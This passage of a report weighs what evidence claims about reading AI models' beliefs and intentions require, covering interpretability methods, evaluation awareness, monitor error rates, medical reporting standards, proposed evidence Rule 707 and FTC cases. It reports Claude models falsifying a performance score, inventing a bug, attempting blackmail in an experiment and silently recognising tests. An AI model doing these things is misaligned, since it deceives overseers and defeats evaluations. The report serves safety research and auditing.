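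The team found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to supply the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands milk to someone. It normally prefers "Mary". The researchers copied activations from a sentence that introduced the names in the opposite order, which should push the model towards "John". Copying the activation along just one direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the preference for "Mary" by 46.7 percent. Copying the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8 percent.

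Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, like unit 1 in the tiny network. If the model really used the direction, this should have made little difference, but the effect fell to 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check: its effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. An effect above 100 percent means that the model on average preferred "John". So the method can find a real representation, but a large effect is not enough to show that it has found one.

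Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such excesses are common. They report results on CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods. One widely used method learns which direction to copy, and its effect there was typically two to three times that of copying the whole activation. The effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. A method whose training rewards larger effects will tend to pick that part and leave out whatever opposes it.

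When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same method to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the two effects side by side. In one example, a small model processed a film review, and the learned direction at the word "cherished" had 8.5 times the effect of the whole activation. At some other words, the learned direction had an effect even though the whole activation had no measurable one. Such an effect is not evidence that the model uses that location. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether the GPT-2 result involves a dormant pathway. Their comparison is useful either way, because it measures the excess without explaining it.

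The J-lens's directions are less exposed to this problem, because Anthropic did not train them to make particular swaps succeed.

### Effects that the intervention misses

Removing part of a model can also understate that part's role, because other parts may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for unrelated prompts, and measured how much every other layer contributed to the answer before and after. In several examples, a later attention layer contributed more and partly made up for the loss, as layer 20 did when the team disabled layer 18.

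The Hydra effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. It was a surprise because the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and might teach it to cope with damage. If removing a suspected belief leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, the model may still have been using that belief, with other layers making up for the loss. Researchers can check for this, as McGrath and colleagues did, by looking for other layers whose contribution grows.

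### An algorithm that fits any network

Some researchers try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, a stronger claim than that it uses one direction. They write down the algorithm's steps and train a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Then they change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and count how often the two outputs agree.

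Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as researchers like. For any network and any algorithm, some map will make them agree perfectly. The proof has five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with pieces of text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer can, with suitable activations, lead to every possible output.
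- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order in which the network computes.
- The network already gives the right answers on the task.

The team's experiments dropped the last assumption. They used maps to compare Pythia models doing a task like the one with Mary and John to an algorithm that first works out the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, randomly initialised models matched the algorithm 100 percent of the time on examples the map had not been trained on, even though these models couldn't do the task at all. Random networks are therefore a necessary control for interventions as well as for probes.

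Maps limited to linear operations, such as rotations, did not have this problem. They came close to a perfect match only once the model had been fully trained. But a network may store some information in ways that no linear map can find, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity to allow. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable number of examples or that it would work on new ones.

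### Four criteria for a belief

An intervention that passes all these checks shows that a model uses some representation. To count as a belief, the representation must also play the right role. Herrmann and Levinstein describe that role with four criteria, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to varying degrees. The same criteria would apply to the claim that Claude believes "this is a test".

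Accuracy means the reading is right when the model should know the answer. The reading should be high for an obvious benchmark question and low for an ordinary request. As with the NLA measure, exam-like wording alone could produce this pattern. Another problem is that developers care most about tests realistic enough to fool the model. If Claude takes such a test for a real request, the correct reading is "not a test", even though it is one. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a belief is reasonable given the model's evidence, which would suit this case better, but they chose accuracy because it is much easier to check.

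Coherence means that a tool's readings fit together. If a tool gives "this is a test" a probability of 0.8, it should give "this is not a test" about 0.2, and "this is a test and someone will read the results" no more than 0.8. It should give "I am being evaluated" nearly the same probability as "this is a test". Researchers can check this without knowing whether the statements are true. But coherence alone is weak evidence, since a representation of "this story is fictional" could be equally coherent. A list of words from the J-lens can't be checked for coherence, because "test" may appear on it whether the model represents "this is a test" or "this is not a test".

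Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model works across subjects, such as coding problems, chemistry questions and staged emails. A signal that works only on coding benchmarks may just reflect their format. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion partly because people can't make much use of a belief if they have to look for it in a different place each time. They also cite evidence that the direction for truth can differ between closely related sentences, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities. A representation that isn't uniform might still be part of a belief that the model stores in several forms.

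Interventions test the criterion of use. In an example Herrmann and Levinstein imagine, a model is choosing what to take out in the rain, and researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the representation functions as a belief should, because the new answer makes sense given the altered belief and the aim of staying dry.

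The blackmail experiment, in which Claude sometimes attempted blackmail after researchers removed the directions for words related to testing, is a partial test of whether Claude uses those directions. But the words included "experiment", "dummy" and "benchmark", so the removal may have damaged Claude's grasp of fiction and experiments in general, as well as a belief about its own situation. A belief should also have different effects depending on what the model wants, which a single change in behaviour can't show. If a model believed it was being tested, it would take more care if it wanted to impress its evaluators, but might take less care if it only wanted to help people and the task had no real user.

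People's beliefs also usually last, so someone who believes they are sitting an exam will usually still believe it a few words later. Herrmann and Levinstein chose not to require that a model's beliefs be stable over time, partly because research on how those beliefs change is at an early stage. Stability matters for evaluation awareness, though, because Anthropic counted a whole conversation as showing awareness if an NLA's output mentioned an evaluation at just one of 50 tokens.

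### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers separates three things a tool might find: concepts, such as "test"; propositions, such as "this is a test", which can be true or false; and attitudes to propositions, such as believing, hoping or supposing that this is a test. He argues that safety research needs all three. If a tool finds only the concepts "kill" and "humans", the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it finds the proposition that a war has broken out but not the attitude, the model might believe this, fear it or have it as a goal.

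He calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability, and proposes as its long-term aim a "thought log" that records a system's important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, part of the log might read:

- Goal: win the game.
- Judgement, with 80 percent confidence: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
- Action: move the queen to f8.

The idea has a precursor in a 1974 thought experiment by David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Lewis did not think anyone could do this in real life, because nobody could know that much about a person. Researchers can know nearly that much about a model, but they lack an accepted theory for inferring beliefs and desires from those facts. Chalmers thinks partial theories are possible and that work on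 AI may help to produce them.

He reviewed the existing tools in 2025 and found that none came close to a thought log. A probe can test only for a proposition that researchers chose in advance, and it can't easily distinguish a belief from a goal. SAEs can find things that nobody was looking for, but these are mostly concepts rather than propositions. Even the concepts are ambiguous. Anthropic found a "sycophancy" feature that was active when Claude flattered people, but a person can flatter without thinking about flattery or intending to flatter. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it often gives a false account of how the model reached its answer.

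One experiment moved from detecting concepts towards reading propositions. Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match the names with the countries. By combining the three, they could read out the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The method worked in a small artificial world where they had fixed the possible names and relations beforehand.

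Among newer tools, the J-lens produces something like a log of concepts. An NLA's text looks much more like a thought log, with phrases about what the model suspects or plans, but the NLA can make up both the proposition and the model's attitude toward it.

Some philosophers object that AI systems have no minds and so can't have beliefs or goals. Chalmers responds by defining broader attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. Research can then continue without settling whether models have minds, but a company that shows its model has a goal in this sense has not shown that the model wants anything in the way a person does.

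### Is "manipulation" a plan?

Intention is a separate attitude from belief, and a case in the J-lens paper shows how hard intention is to establish. During testing, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file that contained the score instead. As Claude typed the false figures, the J-lens listed "manipulation". In the sentence where Claude decided to make the edit, the list included "realistic", which Gurnee and colleagues take as a likely sign that Claude intended the figures to look plausible.

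The transcript shows that Claude falsified the score, even without the J-lens. The J-lens readings are supposed to show what Claude intended. The word "manipulation" in those readings could be part of a plan to mislead someone, but it could also be a label for what Claude was already doing, a sign that Claude recognised the edit as wrong, or an echo of the common programming phrase "data manipulation". The paper reports only the readings for this case, with no intervention to distinguish between these possibilities.

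An active concept can even help a model avoid the thing it names. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Researchers told it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the concept "France" from a group of earlier layers hardly affected Claude's ability to say "France" when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Removing the concept from a later group of layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. So when "France" appears on the list, Claude could be using the concept to say the word or to avoid saying it.

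A concept can also be active in a model and have little effect on what it does. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" immediately appeared high on the J-lens's list, yet in 88 percent of cases Claude went on to argue for the rejected option. If "BUT" reflected an objection, the objection seldom stopped Claude from arguing the other side.

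A plan connects a goal to an action through beliefs about what the action will achieve. Chalmers describes a principle along these lines, which is that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. This suggests experiments on the false score, all of which could start from the same point in the transcript:

- Lock the file. A model that intends to fake the score should look for another way to do so, while one that has merely slipped into editing the wrong file may go back to improving the system.
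- Start with a score that already meets the target. The model should then have no reason to edit it.
- Tell the model that reviewers expect scores in a different range. If it means to fool them, the false figures should move into that range.
- Weaken the direction for "realistic" before the model types any numbers. If the model still edits the file but the figures become less believable, the representation was probably helping to carry out the plan.

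The timing of a J-lens reading helps a little in showing what a model believes or intends. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. "Fake" appeared on the J-lens's list at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception, so it was not an echo of the model's own text. But a model can recognise that a statement is false without intending to deceive anyone.

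### Does a belief have to be inside the model?

All of this assumes that a researcher could find a belief among a model's activations, which many philosophers would dispute. Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter should work out people's beliefs from what they say and do, and Daniel Dennett also based his account of the mind on interpreting behaviour. Decision theorists can derive an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices alone. On views like these, if Claude would act in a wide range of situations as if it were being tested, it believes it is being tested, whatever the J-lens lists.

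These views have much in their favour. People understood one another's beliefs long before anyone could scan a brain, and a dormant pathway or an invented explanation can't mislead a researcher who tests behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside models because they think a model's behaviour provides too little evidence. In 2024 they wrote that models produce only text and do not plan over long periods. That is a weaker reason now that models look for bugs and edit files, as Opus 4.6 did. Researchers can also reset a model and put it in thousands of slightly different situations, which makes its dispositions easier to study than a person's.

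Internal evidence is most valuable when a model responds to signs that it is being tested, because its behaviour is then a less reliable guide. Internal evidence still works best alongside behavioural evidence, since it would be odd to call something inside a model a belief if it made no difference to what the model would do in any situation.

A more practical view is that developers don't need to know whether a model has beliefs if a signal predicts that it is about to cheat and changing the signal prevents the cheating. Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict better than explanations based on beliefs and goals. But he replies that people may be unable to follow an algorithmic explanation, that it doesn't give the model's reasons, and that it can miss patterns that hold across many situations.

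The practical view is right for a monitor that only has to flag conversations for review, but it can fail in situations nobody has tried. Suppose one model behaves well when it believes it is being tested, and another behaves well whenever the text looks like an exam. A signal might predict both models' behaviour perfectly on every existing benchmark. But the models would behave differently if an ordinary user pasted in a question from an old exam, or if a developer made a test look like real work.

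## What evidence should a claim to read a model's thoughts require?

A company that says its model knew it was being tested is claiming much more than a company that says its tool can tell test conversations from real ones, so it should have more evidence. How much more depends on what it claims and on what people will do with the result.

### A graded standard

The standard below is this report's own synthesis, and no court, regulator or scientific body has adopted it. Each claim needs the evidence in its row and in every row above it.

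| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded | "The tool can tell tests from real requests" | Sensitivity and specificity on unseen cases; a clearly worse result on a randomised network or scrambled input; a comparison with simply reading the text |
| Represented | "The model represents that this is a test" | A signal that follows the state when the topic, wording and format change, including when the model is mistaken |
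| Used | "The model acts differently because of it" | An intervention that changes the model's behaviour as predicted, when random changes of the same size do not |
| Believed or intended | "The model believes this is a test" | Experiments in which rival explanations predict different results; effects that fit the model's other beliefs and its goals |

People with no stake in the result should also be able to repeat the work, whichever claim it supports. Neel Nanda's team tried the J-lens on Qwen and confirmed some of Anthropic's findings but failed to reproduce others. A company's own tests rarely provide that kind of information.

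Error rates should be measured over the same unit as the claim. If a company says that a conversation was deceptive, buyers need the error rate per conversation, because a small error rate per token or per turn can add up to a large one. The company should also set its threshold for calling a conversation deceptive before it sees the test results.

Comparing the tool with a reading of the text matters most when a company claims to have found an unspoken thought. If another AI model can flag the same cases by reading the conversation, the tool may still be cheaper or harder to fool, but it hasn't been shown to reveal anything hidden. The most useful test cases have the same words and differ only in the model's internal state.

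A claim that lacks some of this evidence may still be true. The company can usually publish the same result with a weaker verb, such as "detects" instead of "knows".

### Did Claude silently recognise a test?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in the summary of their paper on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that the tool found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. This is a claim about belief, so it needs every kind of evidence in the standard.

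| Requirement | What the paper reports | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on unseen cases | False alarms on real conversations, but no rate of missed cases | Partly |
| Random or scrambled control | None for this measure | No |
| Comparison with reading the text | A discussion of one, but no results | No |
| Intervention | Steering changes the measure and sometimes what Claude writes | Partly |
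| Test of rival explanations | More realistic prompts, and real conversations with harmful requests | Partly |
| Replication by people with no stake | None, though the team released code and NLAs for open models | No |

The team estimated the false alarm rate from 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The measure flagged two of them, or 4 percent. The team treated this as an approximate noise floor and counted the evaluations that scored above 5 percent. But with only 50 transcripts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent. An evaluation that scored 7 percent might be no different from ordinary work, though the 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified is well above that range.

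In both flagged transcripts, Claude was helping someone design an evaluation, and the NLA's text mentioned a test. The measure may therefore respond to evaluations as a topic as well as to a belief by Claude that it is being tested. The topic can't easily explain the SWE-bench result, because those problems ask Claude to fix software and don't discuss evaluations. But the two transcripts do show that a mention of testing is weak evidence that Claude believes it is being tested.

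Small errors by the judging model also matter, because a conversation is flagged if any one of its 50 explanations is. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5 percent of conversations by mistake. The team's hand-graded sample was too small to detect an error rate of one in 1,000. The real conversations are a better check, because the same judge flagged few of them.

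Another worry is that the NLA's verbalizer, a capable language model, might recover some of a problem's words from an activation and recognise the benchmark on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. To test for this, researchers could train a second NLA on a copy of the model with randomised later layers, then count how often its text mentions a test. This would take a lot of computing for Claude but would be manageable for an open model. The team's main stage of NLA training for Google's Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors.

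The paper considers a simpler method, asking Claude afterwards whether the conversation came from an evaluation. It prefers the NLA because the question might prompt Claude to notice clues it had missed, and because a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons not to treat Claude's answer as the truth, but they don't justify leaving out the comparison. If Claude's answers, or those of a separate model that read the transcripts, matched the NLA's flags, the flags might reflect only how much each conversation looked like a test. The team did compare the NLA with what Claude wrote unprompted. That comparison shows that if Claude was aware of being tested, it often didn't say so, but it can't show that Claude was aware.

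The interventions are more persuasive. Besides steering Claude in both directions on six evaluations, the team reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from its audit of Opus 4.6. Six of the nine showed almost no awareness before any intervention. In the other three, subtracting the testing-related pattern from Claude's activations reduced both the NLA measure and Claude's written suspicions, and larger subtractions reduced them more. The pattern therefore influences what Claude writes, but the researchers obtained it by comparing two prompts, not from the NLA's explanations. A more direct experiment would edit an explanation from "this is a test" to "this is a real request" and check whether Claude behaves differently, as the team did with rewards for even numbers. The closest existing evidence is the blackmail experiment, which used a different tool, the J-lens, and a different Claude model.

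The real conversations included some that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. The measure stayed low on these, so it doesn't simply respond to anything alarming. The more realistic prompts are harder to interpret because they changed both the wording of a task and its apparent purpose. Researchers could separate the two with a pair of experiments:

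- Keep the exam-like wording but give a believable reason for it, such as a student revising from an old paper.
- Use casual wording but include clues that the situation is staged, such as dates that can't be right.

If the measure follows Claude's belief, it should be low in the first experiment and high in the second. If it follows the format, the results should be reversed.

The paper supports the claim that NLAs detect something related to testing that Claude often doesn't mention. It provides much of the evidence required for "decoded" and some of the evidence required for "represented" and "used", but "believed" is too strong. Goodfire's 2025 announcement about "internal thoughts" would meet none of the requirements.

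Other work shows that researchers can meet the harder requirements. FAR.AI reported both error rates for its test on two models that denied a hidden goal in the same words, so nobody could have told the denials apart by reading them.

### Reporting rules for medical tests

Medicine has guidelines for reporting such results, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD), which list what researchers should disclose when they test a diagnostic method. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* (2026) summarises the 2015 version, under which researchers should define the index test and the reference test, report their timing, and include a diagram of how patients moved through the study. The index test is the one under study. The reference test is the best available way to establish who has the condition. For a new cancer screening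 test, it might be the examination of a tissue sample under a microscope.

A report on an interpretability tool could follow the same outline:

| Medical report | Report on an interpretability tool |
|---|---|
| Index test | The tool, model version, layer, tokens and threshold |
| Reference test | How researchers know whether the model was in the state |
| Timing | Whether both concern the same moment in the conversation |
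| Patient flow | How many conversations researchers began with, excluded, could not classify and flagged |

The last row would have helped readers of the brain-scan studies. Kozel's team reported mock-crime results for only 25 of 36 volunteers, and a flow diagram shows such exclusions clearly. Researchers who discard a model's unclear replies should report those exclusions too.

The "reference test" row would be empty for Claude's belief that it is being tested, because nobody can observe that belief directly. Researchers can partly fill the row by training models to have known beliefs or goals, but the error rate measured on those models may not apply to others.

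General reporting rules may not be enough for AI. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the plan for an extension called STARD-AI, reported that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidelines. This made it hard to judge the studies' quality or compare their accuracy. A separate checklist, PROBAST, helps reviewers look for bias in the choice of participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis.

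STARD also has a version for abstracts, the short summaries at the start of papers. In *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) stress that abstracts matter because they influence what researchers do next. Company announcements similarly influence a much larger audience. An announcement that gives the share of conversations a tool flagged should therefore also give the false alarm rate and explain how the researchers checked the flags. Good reporting lets readers see which evidence is missing, though it doesn't make a tool accurate.

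### Proposed Rule 707

An American court would ask for some of the same evidence. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 already requires the expert to show that the tool is reliable. The rules are less clear when no expert presents the AI output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

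Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was meant to close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to the output itself. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the judiciary's Standing Committee approved the proposal for public comment in June 2025, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafted the rule, describes a mixed response in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Some commentators thought it was too early for a rule, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules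 Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

In May 2026 Furman's committee rewrote proposed Rule 707 but did not advance it, because it wanted to consult technology experts in the autumn first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, so the rule may never become law.

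The revised draft is still a useful guide to what judges might ask. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider:

- whether the training data represent the people or cases at issue
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
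- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it and have access to it
- whether the other side has enough information about how and why it works

Suppose a customer sues a company and offers an NLA's text as proof that the company's model meant to deceive them. The published checks of NLAs mostly concern claims about the passage a model was reading, so they would do little to validate claims about its motives. The judge in the Semrau case objected to a similar gap between laboratory lies and real ones. The customer would face a further obstacle if only the developer could examine the model's activations.

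The customer's expert would also struggle to explain why the verbalizer produced the words it did. The draft note says that courts should usually exclude a process nobody can explain, but it lets a party overcome this with validation studies showing a low error rate. This exception is sensible because a test can be reliable before anyone understands it. But a validation study needs cases with known answers, and those are hard to find for a model's intentions.

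Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Furman's committee thought hearsay was probably the wrong framework, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin replies that the framework already has ways to separate statements worth admitting from those that aren't. An NLA's text resembles hearsay more than most AI output does, since it is one model's description of what another was thinking.

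### Proof before the advertisement

Companies that sell tools already have to follow advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. Its policy statement, FTC (1984), explains that an advertisement saying "tests prove" something needs at least the tests it mentions. For other claims, the agency decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering:

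- the type of claim and the product
- the consequences if the claim is false, and the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining the evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable

The rule also covers claims that an advertisement reasonably implies. A company must test a claim before publishing it, although the FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order should be.

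Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector was 98 percent accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written something. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content, because Workado had trained or adapted the underlying model to classify only academic writing. As with brain-scan lie detection, a company had sold a test for a harder task than it was built for. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about such a product's effectiveness when it makes the claim.

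In another case, Cox Media Group sold small businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening", which it said used AI to find likely customers from conversations near their smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay $880,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and that two marketing firms will pay $25,000 each. This case was simpler than Workado's because the question was whether the service did anything like what the company described, which could be answered without an error rate.

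The agency has narrowed its approach to AI in other ways. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in December 2025. The original case rested on the possibility that customers would use the service to write fake reviews. But the agency still pursues false or unsupported claims about what AI products can do. In July 2026 it also proposed a policy statement under which misrepresenting how likely an AI system is to be wrong may count as deceiving customers.

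None of these cases involved an interpretability tool. A company that advertised one as detecting lies with 95 percent accuracy would be making an objective claim, and it would need evidence that the tool is that accurate on the kind of text its customers have. The phrase "internal thoughts" is less clearly an objective claim. The company could say that it is a figure of speech, while a customer might reasonably take it to mean that the tool reports what a model is thinking. A research announcement that isn't selling the tool is even less like ordinary advertising. The law is therefore likely to be more effective against false accuracy rates than against vague claims about a model's mind.

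### Different uses need different evidence

The FTC's list of factors includes the consequences of a false claim, and these vary a great deal with how someone uses a tool.

| Use | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | No error rate in advance, but independent evidence before anyone reports the hypothesis as a finding |
| Flagging a conversation for review | Error rates and base rates for real conversations, and a comparison with a text monitor |
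| Certifying a model as safe | Everything in the graded standard, plus the rate of missed cases on models that the tool's developers did not build |
| Proving something in court | Everything in the graded standard, plus error rates for similar cases and access for the other side |

A tool that only suggests hypotheses can be wrong most of the time and still be worth using if its suggestions are easy to check. But it should also save time compared with simpler methods. When Anthropic's auditing agents investigated a model with a hidden motive, an NLA helped the agents that had no training data to search. Agents that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training often found the fictional study behind its behaviour almost at once. The NLA gave them no benefit, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction in that setting.

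A company that flags conversations for review needs to know whether the reviews are worthwhile, but it doesn't have to settle whether the model believes anything. If one flag in 138 is right, as in the earlier calculation for Apollo's probe, the reviews are worthwhile when finding one deceptive conversation justifies the work of 138 reviews. That could easily be true if the model controls something important. NLAs are too slow to flag conversations on a large scale because they write about 500 tokens for every activation they describe, while probes need much less compute.

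Certifying a model as safe is harder because the danger is in what the tool misses. To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses fewer than 5 percent of models with hidden goals, auditors would need to test it on 59 such models and have it catch every one. For fewer than 1 percent, they would need 299. A tool that caught all 13 of the AI Security Institute's model organisms could still miss about 21 percent of similar models, and testing it on thousands of conversations with the same 13 would not fix this. These figures also assume that dangerous models will resemble the ones auditors build, which nobody can guarantee. An interpretability tool should therefore never be the only evidence that a model is safe.

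In court, a party needs to prove what happened in a particular case. Laken could not say which of Semrau's answers were true. Similarly, a tool that is useful on average may be poor evidence of what a model intended in a single reply.

### Would strict standards delay useful tools?

Someone who works on AI safety could object that gathering all this evidence takes too long. Models are changing quickly, and a developer that waits for independent replication before using an imperfect tool may release a dangerous model that the tool would have caught. Researchers could also spend years arguing about what a belief is instead of preventing harm.

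Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also argues for putting usefulness first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific safety problems. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests that researchers can run now and that stand in for the problem they care about. For example, researchers might test whether a tool helps to find a goal they have hidden in a model. They can judge the result without agreeing on a theory of belief. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarises his view as a hope that picking up "90% of the concepts" a model uses, 90 percent of the time, would be a real help alongside other techniques.

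The case for the pragmatic approach is strong in research and monitoring. A partial tool can reduce risk even if it misses a lot, and proxy tasks let researchers discover when an impressive tool doesn't work. The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with simple methods such as prompting, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and using something more complicated only when these fail. This is close to the graded standard's requirement to compare a tool with reading the text, and it is stricter than the practice in some papers that announce new tools.

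Yogesh criticizes this approach in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, arguing that a verbalizer can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor, and that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a measurable result. The first point is right about NLAs, but researchers can do both. Better results on a proxy task are a good reason to use a tool for that task, and researchers can still try to understand why it works. The risk is treating success on the task as proof that the tool's explanations are true. An NLA might help auditors find hidden goals because its text contains useful keywords, even if most of its sentences about motives are false.

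A tool may also miss the concepts that matter most. If plans to deceive are rare, a tool that finds 90 percent of concepts could still miss all of them. The sparse autoencoders in Korznikov's experiment missed most rare features. Such omissions are a much bigger problem for someone certifying a model as safe than for someone looking for leads to investigate.

So a developer should be free to use a tool to find leads before it has enough evidence to present the tool's output as proof. If an NLA's output suggests that a model is sabotaging its work, the developer should investigate immediately, without waiting for anyone to replicate the method. But the developer shouldn't announce that a model has no such intention just because the NLA found no sign of it. A false alarm wastes some time, while false reassurance could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

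Applied this way, the standard would delay few useful tools, because it mostly limits what companies say about them. One drawback is that a company that can't advertise a tool as a mind reader may find it harder to raise money to improve it. But the FTC's order against Workado took the same approach. It did not ban the detector, and Workado can advertise 98 percent accuracy again if it has the evidence.
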